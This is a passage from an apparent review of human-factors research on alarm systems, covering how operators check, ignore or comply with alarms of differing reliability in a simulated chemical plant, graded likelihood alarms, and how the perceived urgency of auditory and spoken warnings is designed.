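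Even though they handled 98% of alarms correctly, participants may have missed a sizeable share of the faulty containers. In the 0.1 group, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm, and only about four of those were faulty. Errors on 2% of alarms amount to less than one container per block, but if all the errors were misses, participants let through about a fifth of the faulty containers that the alarm had caught.

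### Checking green lights

Participants could also check containers with a green light. They almost never did when the NPV was 0.98, but they checked about 40% of them when it was 0.93. The detector missed about one faulty container per 100 in the first case and between three and four in the second, so a few extra misses had a large effect on reliance.

These checks were hardly worth making. At an NPV of 0.93, a participant who trusted a green light had a 7% chance of losing four points, an average loss of about 0.3 points. About 53 of every 100 containers in this group had a green light, so participants made about 21 of these checks per block and found one or two faulty containers.

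The result also bears on whether false alarms make people rely less on green lights. Participants in the first experiment may have relied on green lights only because they couldn't check the raw data. Participants in the second experiment could check it, but they still left almost every green light unchecked when only one alarm in ten was correct (a PPV of 0.1). Reliance fell in the next group, where a smaller share of alarms were false but green lights were less accurate. In this experiment, people seem to have judged green lights by how often they were right.

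### Longer checks

The third experiment tested whether people would check less if checking took more effort. Its 60 students, 12 at each PPV, had to inspect both the temperature and pressure of a container to be sure about it, which took about 14 seconds instead of eight.

The pattern hardly changed, and checking was still the most common response at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms, one each in the groups with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Participants checked somewhat less overall than in the second experiment, and the drop was clearer for green lights than for alarms.

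By the formula above, a 14-second check should have reduced a participant's score by about two points, so checking would at best have broken even at every PPV. But the longer checks do not seem to have taken more from participants' other work. They completed 59.0 chemical orders on average, almost the same as the 58.8 in the first block of the second experiment, so they may not have been determined to check regardless of the points lost.

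That is hard to reconcile with the length of the checks. Checking 42 alarms for 14 seconds each takes almost ten minutes, which would leave time for fewer than 20 orders in a 13-minute block at the first experiment's pace. Participants must have worked faster between checks, or the checks must have made the block longer. Either way, doubling the length of a check probably did not double the points participants lost by making it, so this was a weaker test of people's willingness to give up points to check than it appears.

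### A third task

In the fourth experiment, another 60 students used the original eight-second check but had a third task, replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

This led people to ignore alarms again, though mainly at the lowest PPV. In the 0.1 group, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, people now complied with most alarms without checking them. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

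Participants also left more green lights unchecked. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9%, compared with about 40% in the second experiment. Even at an NPV of 0.72, where more than a quarter of green lights were wrong, they checked only about 30%.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that busy people trusted the alarm system more. They cite McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), who found that a higher workload increased compliance with moderately reliable aids. But more trust in the system cannot explain why people in the 0.1 group ignored its alarms. That result is closer to Bliss and Dunn's (2000) finding that workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect.

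A simpler explanation for both changes is that checking took time from other work, which earned more points in the fourth experiment. Participants there completed 49.7 orders and 11.8 coolant exchanges on average, worth about 163 points, whereas other work in the second experiment had earned about 92 points per block. They therefore lost nearly twice as many points for time spent away from that work, and they dropped the checks that gained them least. At a PPV of 0.1, people who skipped the check ignored the alarm, and at 0.7 they complied with it.

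The experiment cannot show whether people were weighing points in this way or were simply too busy to start a check within five seconds. A longer deadline would lead people to check more often if they had been too busy, but would make little difference if they were weighing points. In that case, awarding fewer points for the coolant task would lead to more checks.

### Why people check to avoid a miss

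Operators face the same uncertainty at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, because ignoring every alarm at 0.1 and complying with every alarm at 0.9 are each wrong 10% of the time. Both errors carried the same penalty in the second experiment, but people at 0.9 mostly accepted a 10% risk of a needless response, while people at 0.1 checked almost every alarm to avoid a 10% risk of a miss. Even in the fourth experiment, people checked significantly more at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7.

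The number of alarms may explain part of this asymmetry. The 0.9 group had many more alarms than the 0.1 group, so checking every alarm would have taken the 0.9 group almost ten minutes and the 0.1 group less than six. But complying took a few clicks and ignoring took none, so each check added slightly less work in the 0.9 group.

Wiczorek and Meyer's 2016 experiment gives cleaner evidence, because students re-checked "no target" cues more often even when both kinds of cue were equally common and accurate.

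Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people consider a miss worse than a needless response, regardless of the payment scheme. The story about running a chemical plant may have encouraged this. The second is that people forgive themselves more easily for a mistake made by following a system than for one made by ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which Bar-Eli and colleagues studied in goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

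Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the danger. Participants did a low-risk monitoring task, helped by what the experimenters called an "assistant system". Its cues were right 90% of the time in one group and 10% in the other. The group with the unreliable cues put a lot of effort into checking them and the other group did not, almost exactly as in the earlier experiment. Günzler and Manzey concluded that people have a general bias towards following automated advice, whether or not the situation is risky.

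This shows that the asymmetry can occur without a dangerous setting, but it does not rule out a dislike of misses. Failing to notice something may feel worse than responding needlessly, even when nothing bad will follow. Wiczorek and Meyer's low-risk condition had a similar problem. They called the two answers "tissue A" and "tissue B" to make them seem equivalent, but students were still looking for a digit that only one kind of image contained. The students again re-checked the cue more often when it indicated that the digit was absent.

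Perceived danger affected re-checking in that experiment. The cancer story increased re-checks of "no target" cues more than re-checks of "target" cues, as one would expect if people were trying to avoid misses.

Participants in the second experiment checked about 40% of the plant's green-light containers, even though the green light was right 93% of the time. This also counts against a simple bias towards following advice, because the system recommended letting those containers pass. A dislike of misses explains both these checks and the checks of unreliable alarms.

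A preference for action could also explain both, because every miss in the plant came from doing nothing. An experiment could separate this preference from a dislike of misses by sending every container for rework unless the participant released it. A participant who ignored an unreliable alarm would then have to act to let the container through. People who dislike misses should still check before releasing it, but people who only dislike inaction should release it more readily.

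### What over-checking costs

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checks at low PPVs "over-checking" because the checks take time that could go to other tasks. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, participants completed an average of 60.5 chemical orders in the second experiment, compared with 74.7 in the first. The difference of 14 orders was worth about 21 points per block.

Much of that time was still well spent. At a PPV of 0.3, participants responded correctly to 95% of about 47 alarms, whereas ignoring every alarm would have been correct for 70%. The roughly 12 additional correct decisions were worth 47 points, more than twice the value of the lost orders. At a PPV of 0.1, participants responded correctly to 98% of about 42 alarms, compared with 90% if they had ignored them all. That improvement was worth only 13 points, so checking left them about eight points worse off.

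These figures are rough because they use the average number of orders across all three groups and because the two experiments tested different people. Still, they suggest that participants checked alarms too much only at the lowest PPV, and that even there the loss was small. If participants had lost eight points per miss instead of four, the same checks would have gained them about 27 points. In most safety-related work, a miss is worse than a needless response by a much larger factor than it was here, so checking this often may be good practice there.

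Checking can also take time away from other people. A nurse who walks to every monitor that sounds has less time for patients whose monitors are silent, and a count of correct responses to alarms would not include that loss. In the plant simulation, checking could cause only one kind of work to be lost, and every participant knew exactly what that work was worth.

### Checks that find nothing

When 10% of alarms are true, an operator has to check ten, on average, to find one real problem. In the plant experiment, participants in the 0.1 group encountered a true alarm about every three minutes, so their checks regularly found real problems. True alarms can be much rarer in real workplaces. With 20 alarms a shift and a PPV of 1%, an operator would see one true alarm every five shifts on average, and more than a third of operators would find no real problem in their first 100 checks.

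The experiments cannot show whether people would keep checking under those conditions. The participants were students, and each worked with the alarm for less than an hour. Ignoring became less common over the two blocks of the second experiment, which is encouraging, but two 13-minute blocks gave participants little time to tire of checking. Experienced operators may also have learned to recognise typical false alarms, which would let them check those alarms faster or skip them with good reason.

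Real checks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a check recognises every false alarm but overlooks a share m of the real dangers. Its average cost is then

$$v + PPV \times m \times L$$

Suppose an alarm has a PPV of 10%, and a miss causes a loss of 19 units, a needless response 1 and a check 0.5. The average loss is then 0.9 units for complying, 1.9 for ignoring the alarm and 0.5 for a perfect check. If the check overlooks 30% of real dangers, its average loss rises to about 1.07, and the operator would do better to comply without checking. An easy but superficial check can therefore do harm if it persuades people to dismiss alarms they would otherwise have obeyed. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people use it as readily as their participants did.

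The paper recommends that designers give operators raw data they can check easily and a moderate workload. The fourth experiment suggests that operators need both, because even a check that is always available and always right is of little use if they have no time to make it.

Where operators cannot check the raw data and a miss would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV. Airline pilots usually have such orders for their collision-avoidance system, and control-room operators in chemical plants often have them too. These orders are easier to follow when each response causes little disruption or alarms are rare. A plant that had to stop production for every alarm could hardly follow them if 99% of the alarms were false.

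## Alarms that state how likely the danger is

A binary alarm gives the same signal whether the detector's score is just over the threshold or far above it, even though a score far above it is much more likely to mean real danger. A *likelihood alarm* has several levels that show how probable the danger is, so an operator who has no time to check every alarm can start with the ones most likely to be real.

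### Several thresholds on one detector

The simplest likelihood alarm has two thresholds. It stays silent when the score is below the lower one, gives a weak alarm when the score is between the two, and gives a strong alarm when the score is above the upper one. The weak alarm might be an amber light with the words "possible fault", and the strong one a red light with the word "fault", though colour and wording also affect how urgent an alarm seems.

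Let H₁ and F₁ be the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the lower threshold, and H₂ and F₂ the same rates at the upper one. The PPV of a strong alarm follows from the usual formula with H₂ and F₂. Weak alarms cover the dangers and harmless events that cross only the lower threshold, so with base rate p

$$PPV_{\text{weak}} = \frac{p(H_1-H_2)}{p(H_1-H_2)+(1-p)(F_1-F_2)}$$

Adding a level to an alarm only gives the operator information that a binary alarm leaves out. It doesn't make the detector more sensitive, and it can't make every alarm more credible, because the PPV of all the alarms together is a weighted average of the PPVs of the levels. Any gain in the PPV of strong alarms is offset by a loss in the PPV of weak ones.

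Some warnings have levels that indicate something other than how likely the danger is. For example, a car's collision warning may start gently and become more insistent as the time to impact gets shorter. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, distinguish these from likelihood alarms, which give a weak or a strong alarm depending on the strength of the evidence. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level collision alert, but Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that it was a true likelihood alarm, because its levels indicated distances between aircraft.

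### Splitting 100 alarms

Suppose a binary alarm sounds 100 times and 30 of the alarms are true. A second threshold divides them into 25 strong alarms, of which 20 are true, and 75 weak ones, of which 10 are true. The PPV is then 0.8 for strong alarms and about 0.13 for weak ones. An operator who cannot check the alarms would get these results:

| Policy | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Wasted responses |
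|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Respond to none | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Respond only to strong alarms | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Match, with a binary alarm | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Match at each level | 17 | 13 | 13 |

A person who responds only to strong alarms responds 25 times and catches 20 dangers. With the binary alarm, 25 responses chosen at random would catch seven or eight. But the person who ignores weak alarms misses the other ten dangers, a third of the total.

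Operators who match would respond 30 times with either alarm, because matching produces, on average, as many responses as there are true alarms. The levels only shift those responses toward alarms that are more likely to be true, which nearly doubles the number of dangers caught.

Responding to the weak alarms as well would catch ten more dangers and waste 65 more responses. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than 6.5 times as bad as a needless response. If it is 19 times as bad, an operator who cannot check should respond to every alarm, whatever its level. Ignoring the weak alarms would then be almost three times as bad as responding to every alarm, but less than half as bad as probability matching with a binary alarm. How much a likelihood alarm helps therefore depends on what people would have done without one.

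### The first likelihood alarms

The idea came from aviation. According to Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award*, NASA gave $49,995 in 1985 to a small company in Indiana, where Robert Sorkin led work on a "likelihood alarm display" that would show pilots how likely a problem was.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz published an experiment on the idea in 1988. Their display had four levels. Two of these covered cases in which a binary alarm would stay silent, so participants could tell a confident "all clear" from a doubtful one. Participants did a main task at the same time. It made little difference whether they saw or heard the alerts.

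The likelihood display improved performance on the alarm task, but only when workload was high. Later accounts differ on whether it also helped with the main task. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, report that it improved performance on both tasks without demanding more attention. Wiczorek and Manzey write that it was no better than a binary alarm for the main task. Both could be right if the main task improved compared with having no alarm. Only four people took part, so the experiment showed little more than that the idea was worth testing.

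### Engine alarms in a simulated cockpit

Bustamante and Bliss (2005) ran a larger test, reported in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Thirty students did a tracking task and managed fuel tanks, while engine alarms appeared on a second screen at right angles to the first. A student who responded to an alarm saw the oil temperature and pressure of two engines, then decided whether to reset the system.

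Each student completed a 30-minute session with a binary alarm and another with a likelihood alarm. In both sessions, the detector gave 100 alarms, of which 18 were true. The likelihood alarm divided them into 84 weak alarms, of which 4 were true, and 16 strong ones, of which 14 were true. The PPVs were 18% for the binary alarm, 5% for weak alarms and 88% for strong ones. The researchers told the students these figures beforehand.

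| Share that students responded to | Binary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 54% | 37% |
| True alarms | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms | 54% | 27% |

With the binary alarm, the students responded to true and false alarms at almost the same rate because the two looked and sounded alike. With the likelihood alarm, they responded less often overall but to many more of the true alarms. The increase in responses to true alarms was larger when workload was high. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload and Likelihood*, which evidently covers the same 30 students, Bustamante (2005) reports that they also did the engine-monitoring task better with the likelihood alarm.

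Under the scoring rules, a student who checked the engines and then made the right decision scored six points more than one who ignored a true alarm, and one point less than one who ignored a false alarm. Responding was therefore worthwhile whenever an alarm had more than about a 14% chance of being true. With the binary alarm, students who cared only about points in this task should have responded to every alarm, which would have alerted them to all 18 malfunctions. With the likelihood alarm, they should have ignored the weak alarms and would have missed four malfunctions. The likelihood alarm nevertheless improved safety in this experiment because the actual students, busy with other work, ignored almost half of the binary alarms.

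In a similar simulated flight, Clark and Bustamante gave each of 40 students either a binary or a likelihood alarm. They made malfunctions either rare, so that the alarm's overall PPV was 10%, or common, so that it was 90%. When the PPV was 10%, the likelihood alarm raised average accuracy from 0.51 to 0.77. When it was 90%, average accuracy was 0.50 with both alarms.

Students in the 90% condition responded to practically every alarm, so they were right about 90% of the time despite an accuracy score of 0.50. The score seems to be the average of the share of true alarms answered and the share of false alarms ignored, so anyone who answers every alarm scores 0.50. If so, the likelihood alarm in the 10% condition raised responses to true alarms from about 42% to 70% and cut responses to false ones from about 40% to 16%. In the 90% condition it had nothing to improve, since people already trusted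 every alarm enough to respond.

### Attention and other work

If operators respond to fewer false alarms, they should have more time for other work. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in the simulated chemical plant with 60 participants in four groups. Two groups had a binary alarm and two had a three-level alarm (green, amber and red). One group with each type of alarm could check a container by counting the marks on a picture.

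Every alarm system had the same lower threshold. Out of 100 containers, 30 were faulty and 68 set off an alarm. The binary alarm showed a red light for all 68, with a PPV of 43%. The three-level alarm showed red for 16 (PPV 88%) and amber for the other 52 (PPV 29%).

Among participants who couldn't check the alarms, the group with the binary alarm responded to 67% of them. The group with the three-level alarm responded to 99% of the red lights but only 31% of the amber ones. This group made significantly fewer mistakes than the binary group and completed more chemical orders.

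Wiczorek and Manzey write that the three-level alarm reduced both misses and needless repairs. However, judging from their response rates, both groups responded to about 19 of the 29 true alarms, while needless repairs fell from about 26 to 13. If so, the three-level alarm saved effort without making the plant noticeably safer.

When participants could check, those with the binary alarm checked 92% of alarms. Those with the three-level alarm checked 92% of amber lights but only 37% of red lights, and complied with the other red lights without checking. This amounts to about 54 checks per 100 containers with the three-level alarm, compared with 63 with the binary alarm. The two groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with the three-level alarm completed more orders. The abstract's claim that checking reduced other work only with the binary alarm is too strong, because the statistical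 interaction that would show this was far from significant.

Bustamante found that access to raw data didn't help people who already had likelihood information. Wiczorek and Manzey plausibly suggest that this was because the gauges in that experiment left at least 12% uncertainty. A strong alarm was already 88% likely to be true, so checking the gauges could hardly have removed the remaining doubt.

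Participants also trusted the three-level alarm more, although it used the same detector. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that when people find nothing wrong, they see a red light as an error but not an amber one, because amber means only that something may be wrong.

### Three levels or four

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether finer grades would help more by giving 44 students a binary, three-level or four-level alarm in the plant. The students had no way to check the containers. The four-level alarm split the three-level alarm's 52 amber lights into 18 amber lights with a PPV of 50% and 34 yellow lights with a PPV of 18%.

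Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) reported results for 59 students, including results with a stricter binary alarm. This alarm sounded only for containers that would have produced a red or amber light on the four-level alarm, and its PPV was 69%. The 44 students are probably among these 59, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The table gives average responses per 100 containers. The last two columns are calculated from the PPVs, and the last row assumes 34 alarms from the stricter system.

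| Alarm | Responses | Faulty containers caught, of 30 | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 amber | 17 | 11 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |
| Binary, higher threshold | 34 of 34 | 23 | 11 |

In the first paper, participants made significantly fewer mistakes with the four-level alarm than with the three-level alarm, and significantly fewer with the three-level alarm than with the binary one. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, as the number of misses did not differ significantly. The 2020 paper used more cautious tests. People with the four-level alarm were still significantly better at telling faulty containers from good ones than people with the ordinary binary alarm, but performance with the three-level alarm did not differ significantly from either.

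The stricter binary alarm beat all the others on this measure, and led to the fewest misses even though it was designed to miss more. Its users all had the same score, because they responded to every alarm and to no green light. They missed only the faulty containers that the alarm missed, about seven in 30. With the ordinary binary alarm, the detector missed about one faulty container, and participants ignored the alarms for about 13 more.

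This fits the first plant experiment, where response rates were much higher at a PPV of 0.7 than at 0.5. The stricter alarm combined 16 very credible alarms with 18 doubtful ones, and together they were credible enough that participants responded to all of them. When the doubtful alarms had their own amber light, participants responded to only two-thirds of them.

However, the payment scheme favoured the stricter alarm. Operators lost two points for either a miss or a needless repair, so an alarm with a PPV of 18% was not worth a response. Each container had a 30% chance of being faulty before any light came on, so a yellow light meant a fault was less likely than average. Operators who stood to lose more from a miss might have responded to more of the low-threshold alarms. The result is good evidence against a low threshold where people will ignore many of the alarms, but not where they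 have strong reasons to respond to all of them.

The results of the 2020 experiment are consistent with those of an earlier one by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009). In that experiment, according to Wiczorek and Manzey, a likelihood alarm with a low first threshold did no better than a binary alarm prone to misses. Colcombe also found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

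### Do weak alarms teach people to ignore them?

Bustamante and Bliss acknowledge an old worry that likelihood displays could make pilots less responsive and so less safe. The experiments support the part about responsiveness. People responded to fewer alarms in total when the alarms had levels, and almost nobody responded to a yellow light in the four-level system. Wiczorek and Manzey say that the likelihood alarm moves the cry-wolf effect to the weak alarms rather than eliminating it.

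The defence of graded alarms is that people ignore many alarms anyway. With a binary alarm, people can't tell which alerts are more likely to be true, so they ignore true and false ones at the same rate. Graded alarms at least lead them to ignore mostly the alerts that are probably false. The neglect also showed no sign of spreading to strong alarms, since participants in the plant study responded to essentially all of them. But each test block lasted about 15 or 20 minutes, which is too short to show how people respond after months of false amber lights.

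The defence works less well when many real dangers set off only a weak alarm. In the plant's three-level system, 15 of the 29 true alarms were amber, so an operator who ignored amber lights would miss about half the dangers the detector found. In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, only 4 of the 18 true alarms were weak, because that detector was much more sensitive. Ignoring weak alarms is therefore far more dangerous when the detector is less sensitive.

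Being able to check an alarm affects how people respond more than the number of alarm levels does. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, the group with no way to check amber lights ignored most of them, while a different group that could check them did so 92% of the time. People can reasonably act on a weak alarm that means "look at this when you can", but they mostly have reason to ignore one that requires a full response to a 29% chance of danger.

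If people will ignore the weakest level whatever happens, the designer could remove it. In the four-level system, replacing yellow lights with silence would have halved the number of alarms, and participants would have caught almost as many faulty containers, since they responded to only one yellow light in 34. Zirk and colleagues still recommend four levels as a compromise, because designers could be held responsible for dangers the alarm misses and are unlikely to accept one that misses more. This is realistic about designers, but a yellow light that everyone ignores does little for safety, and after an accident it may shift the blame from the designer to the operator who ignored it.

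### When extra levels help

An extra level is useful if it leads the operator to act differently. An operator who can only respond to an alarm or ignore it needs to know only whether the alarm's PPV is above the threshold for responding, so four levels reduce to two groups.

In the four-level condition, ten of the 14 participants ignored nearly all yellow lights, as if they were green, and half responded to nearly all amber lights, as if they were red. Zirk and colleagues had feared that people would simplify the system because four levels were too complicated. But simplifying it was also a sensible way to earn points, since a yellow light was never worth a response. An amber light was true exactly half the time, so responding and ignoring were equally good apart from the effort, and it is not surprising that participants differed in how they treated it.

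A third kind of alarm becomes useful when operators can check an alarm as well as ignore it or comply. In the earlier example, where a check lost 1 point and a mistake lost 4, the best policy was to ignore alarms with a PPV below 25%, check those between 25% and 75%, and comply with the rest. With the plant's four-level alarm, the operator would ignore yellow lights, check amber ones and comply with red ones, which takes 18 checks per 100 containers. A three-level alarm combines yellow and amber into one light with a PPV of 29%, so the operator should check all 52 containers that trigger it. The fourth level would save 34 checks but let through about six faulty containers.

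Extra levels can also help when an operator's threshold for responding changes. A controller might answer amber alarms in a quiet hour and ignore them during a rush, which is impossible if amber and red alarms look the same. A single alarm threshold high enough for the rush would hide alarms that the controller had time to answer in the quiet hour. Zirk and colleagues mention another solution, letting operators adjust the threshold themselves, but few researchers have tested it.

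Experiments on alarms with more than four levels don't show how many levels are best. As Zirk and colleagues summarise them, St. John and Manes (2002) found that a six-level alarm worked better than a binary one in a visual search where people could check each location by holding the mouse over it for a second. They didn't test a likelihood alarm with fewer levels. Shurtleff (1991) had people identify shapes as friends or foes using alarms with four, six or eight levels. The four- and eight-level alarms were significantly better than a binary one, but the three didn't differ significantly from each other.

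The PPV of each level changes with the base rate, however many levels there are. If only 1 container in 100 were faulty, the plant's thresholds would give a red light a PPV of about 14% and an amber one about 1%. With six in seven red lights false, operators might soon treat red as the participants treated yellow. To keep a strong alarm credible where dangers are rare, the designer has to find a better detector or raise the upper threshold, which moves more real dangers into the weak level. In Bustamante and Bliss's study, malfunctions occurred in only 1% of the seconds monitored, and strong alarms still had a PPV of 88%. But their simulated detector was accurate, catching 99% of malfunctions with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

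## How urgent a warning seems, and matching urgency to hazard

In the plant's three-level alarm, a red light meant that a container was probably faulty. *The Effects of Warning Format and Keyboard Layout on Reaction Times* (James and James, 1989) used red for cockpit problems that needed immediate action. Likelihood and urgency are easy to confuse, but a fault can be nearly certain without being urgent.

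A warning can convey how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how soon somebody must act. A slow leak in a ship's hull may be certain and very serious yet leave hours for repairs, while a pan about to boil over needs attention within seconds but would cause little harm. The decision rules above represent likelihood by the PPV, severity by the harm from a miss and time pressure by the harm from each second of delay.

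*Perceived urgency* is how pressing a warning seems to the person receiving it, and people seem to judge it partly by importance. Cunningham and McGregor (2020), in *Evaluating use of the Doppler Effect to Enhance Auditory Alerts*, played ten alerts, from a smoke alarm to an email sound, to 100 university staff and students. Ratings of urgency and importance correlated at 0.82, while ratings of danger correlated with each at just under 0.6. The researchers did not ask how likely each alert was to be true, and a sound heard out of context gives little basis for a guess.

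### What makes a sound seem urgent

Much of this research builds warnings with a method that Roy Patterson proposed for civil aircraft in 1982. The designer starts with a pulse of sound lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds and plays it several times, at different pitches and intervals, to make a burst of one or two seconds. Several bursts with silences between them form the complete warning. The designer can then make a warning more urgent without making it louder, because very loud alarms startle people and drown out conversation.

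In *Improving auditory warning design*, Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991) tested these properties in two series of experiments. The first varied the pulse, including its pitch, its harmonics (the higher frequencies that give a sound its timbre) and how its volume rises and falls. The second varied the burst, including its speed, rhythm, pitch range and melody. The researchers then used the results to design 13 warnings and predict their order of urgency. Listeners' rankings agreed closely with the prediction.

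Higher-pitched, faster and more repetitive sounds generally seem more urgent. So do inharmonic sounds, in which the higher frequencies are not whole-number multiples of the lowest one. In *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, Hellier (1991) looked at whether urgent sounds seem to last longer. Speeding up a sound did make it seem longer, but another change that raises urgency made it seem shorter, so perceived length can explain at most part of why some sounds seem more urgent.

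Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, measured the size of some of these effects with twelve psychology students. Separate experiments varied the number of repetitions, the speed and the length of bursts of sound. Each experiment used seven bursts, all made from the same 200-millisecond pulse at the same volume. The students first ranked the bursts by urgency, three at a time, then rated each from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most urgent sound they could imagine. They largely agreed on the order in each experiment.

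The "repetitions" and "length" experiments both used bursts of 2 to 12 pulses with the same short gaps, so the bursts also had the same total lengths. The pulses alternated between two pitches in the repetition experiment and stayed at one pitch in the length experiment, so the larger effect of repetition probably comes from the alternating pitch.

### How much change doubles the urgency

The researchers fitted their ratings to Stevens's power law, a standard formula for how strongly people perceive a physical change. If U is perceived urgency and x is a property such as speed, then

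$$U = kx^m$$

The constant k depends on the rating scale, and the exponent m measures how strongly urgency responds to the property. Plotting the logarithm of U against the logarithm of x gives a straight line with slope m. To double the urgency, the designer has to multiply x by

$$2^{1/m}$$

Hellier and Edworthy measured speed by how many pulses would fit into 2.5 seconds and found that perceived urgency rose with speed to the power of 0.61. Doubling the urgency takes 2^(1/0.61), or about 3.1 times the speed. Their slowest burst had a pulse every 1,150 milliseconds and a predicted urgency rating of about 29, and a pulse every 370 milliseconds would raise the rating to about 59. Tripling the original urgency would take about six times the speed, which is impossible because each pulse lasts 200 milliseconds. A designer who needs a wider range has to change other properties of the sound too.

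Park and Jang (1999), in *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency*, applied the same formula to a spoken car warning, "break oil leakage". Ten native English speakers and ten Koreans rated how urgent each version seemed by drawing lines and choosing numbers.

| Study | Property | Exponent | Change needed to double urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellier and Edworthy | Repetitions | 0.69 | 2.7 times as many |
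| Hellier and Edworthy | Speed | 0.61 | 3.1 times as fast |
| Hellier and Edworthy | Length | 0.49 | 4.1 times as long |
| Park and Jang | Pitch, native English speakers | 0.879 | 2.2 times as high |
| Park and Jang | Pitch, Korean speakers | 1.057 | 1.9 times as high |
| Park and Jang | Speech rate | 1.687 | 1.5 times as fast |

Speeding up the voice from 120 to about 180 words a minute should double the urgency. Park and Jang's table of such changes contains an error, because the figures it gives for a 50% increase in urgency would halve it. For a 50% increase, the voice should speak at about 1.3 times the original rate.

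In *Improving auditory warning design*, Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) fitted power functions relating urgency to speed, pitch, repetition and inharmonicity. For three of these properties, they calculated changes that should add equal amounts of urgency, combined the changes in new sounds and predicted how the sounds would rank in urgency. The predicted and actual rankings were highly correlated. According to Cunningham and McGregor, speed needed the least change to produce large differences in urgency.

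Predicting the order is easier than predicting the size of each difference, and Park and Jang's data suggest that exponents can be badly wrong about size. In their first experiment, the same 20 people heard versions that differed in pitch, speech rate, voice and intonation. Based on the exponent in the table, raising the pitch from 125 to 255 Hz should have made the warning seem 87% more urgent to native English speakers, but it seemed only about 18% more urgent. The prediction for speech rate was much better. The predicted increase was 83%, and the actual increase was about 70%.

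The higher pitch was outside the range that Park and Jang used to estimate the exponent, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that people spread their ratings over whatever differences they hear. If only pitch varies, they give noticeably different ratings even to sounds that are close in pitch, but in a mixed set other differences may affect the ratings more. Real workplaces have mixed sets of sounds, so a designer can start with an exponent from an experiment that varied one property but then has to test the whole set.

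How much each property changes also matters. Cunningham and McGregor concluded that changes in volume affected urgency much more than changes in pitch. But in their medical alarm, for example, amplitude roughly doubled during the sound while pitch rose by only about 6%, so the comparison is weak evidence about which property has the stronger effect.

### Colours and words

How urgent a spoken warning seems can depend on both what the word means and how it is said. In *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, Hellier, Weedon and colleagues had people rate the words "deadly", "danger", "warning", "caution" and "note" spoken at different speeds. In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues found that ratings of such words also depended on whether the speaker sounded urgent. A designer could therefore make "danger" seem less urgent by having a calm voice say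 it.

Red, amber and green are a common code for priority, but the plant's three-level alarm used the same colours for probability. An operator who moved between the two systems could reasonably read amber as a probable but minor problem in one and a possible serious problem in the other. Words can express probability and urgency separately. For example, "possible fire, check now" conveys low certainty and high urgency, which is hard to do with one colour or tone.

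People may not need many levels of urgency. When NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, studied how urgent drivers found various road events, the ratings fell into three groups: high threat, caution and no urgency.

### Matching the signal to the hazard

*Urgency mapping* means giving the most urgent signals to the most urgent situations and less urgent signals to the rest. Hellier and Edworthy's *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings* describes this as a well-established aim of warning design and the power law as a tool for achieving it.

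Matching urgency to hazard can speed up the right responses even if PPV stays the same. Suppose an operator loses 6 points by interrupting other work, and the next convenient moment is 10 seconds away. Two kinds of alarm are equally common, and 15% of each kind are true. When an alarm is true, each second of delay loses 5 points for the first kind and 1 point for the second. By the earlier formula, an immediate response is worthwhile above a PPV of 12% for the first kind and 60% for the second. An operator who can tell the alarms apart should respond at once to the first kind and finish other work before responding to the second. If both alarms sound the same, the average loss is 3 points a second, the threshold is 20%, and the operator should let both wait.

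Many working alarms do not seem to have matched urgency to hazard. James and James wrote that the warning sounds in military aircraft were generally too loud and strident, and that pilots tended to react by pressing the mute or cancel button first. According to *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, designers deliberately made hospital alarms loud to get attention, although many had little clinical relevance. If trivial and critical alarms are all loud and harsh, a nurse cannot tell from the sound which patient to see first.

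An abstract from the *ASA 129th Meeting* (1995), an acoustics conference, states that some workplaces have a "serious mismatch" between how urgent warnings seem and how urgent the situations are. The claim is the motivation for an experiment on pitch, spacing and volume, so it is expert opinion, not a measurement.

In *The Design of an Auditory Alarm Concept for a Paper Mill*, Sirkka, Fagerlönn and colleagues studied and then redesigned the alarms at a mill in northern Sweden. The control-room operators found the old alarms annoying, too similar to one another and often unnecessary. They concentrated on silencing the alarms instead of solving the underlying problems. One shift team turned off the speakers and forgot to tell the next team.

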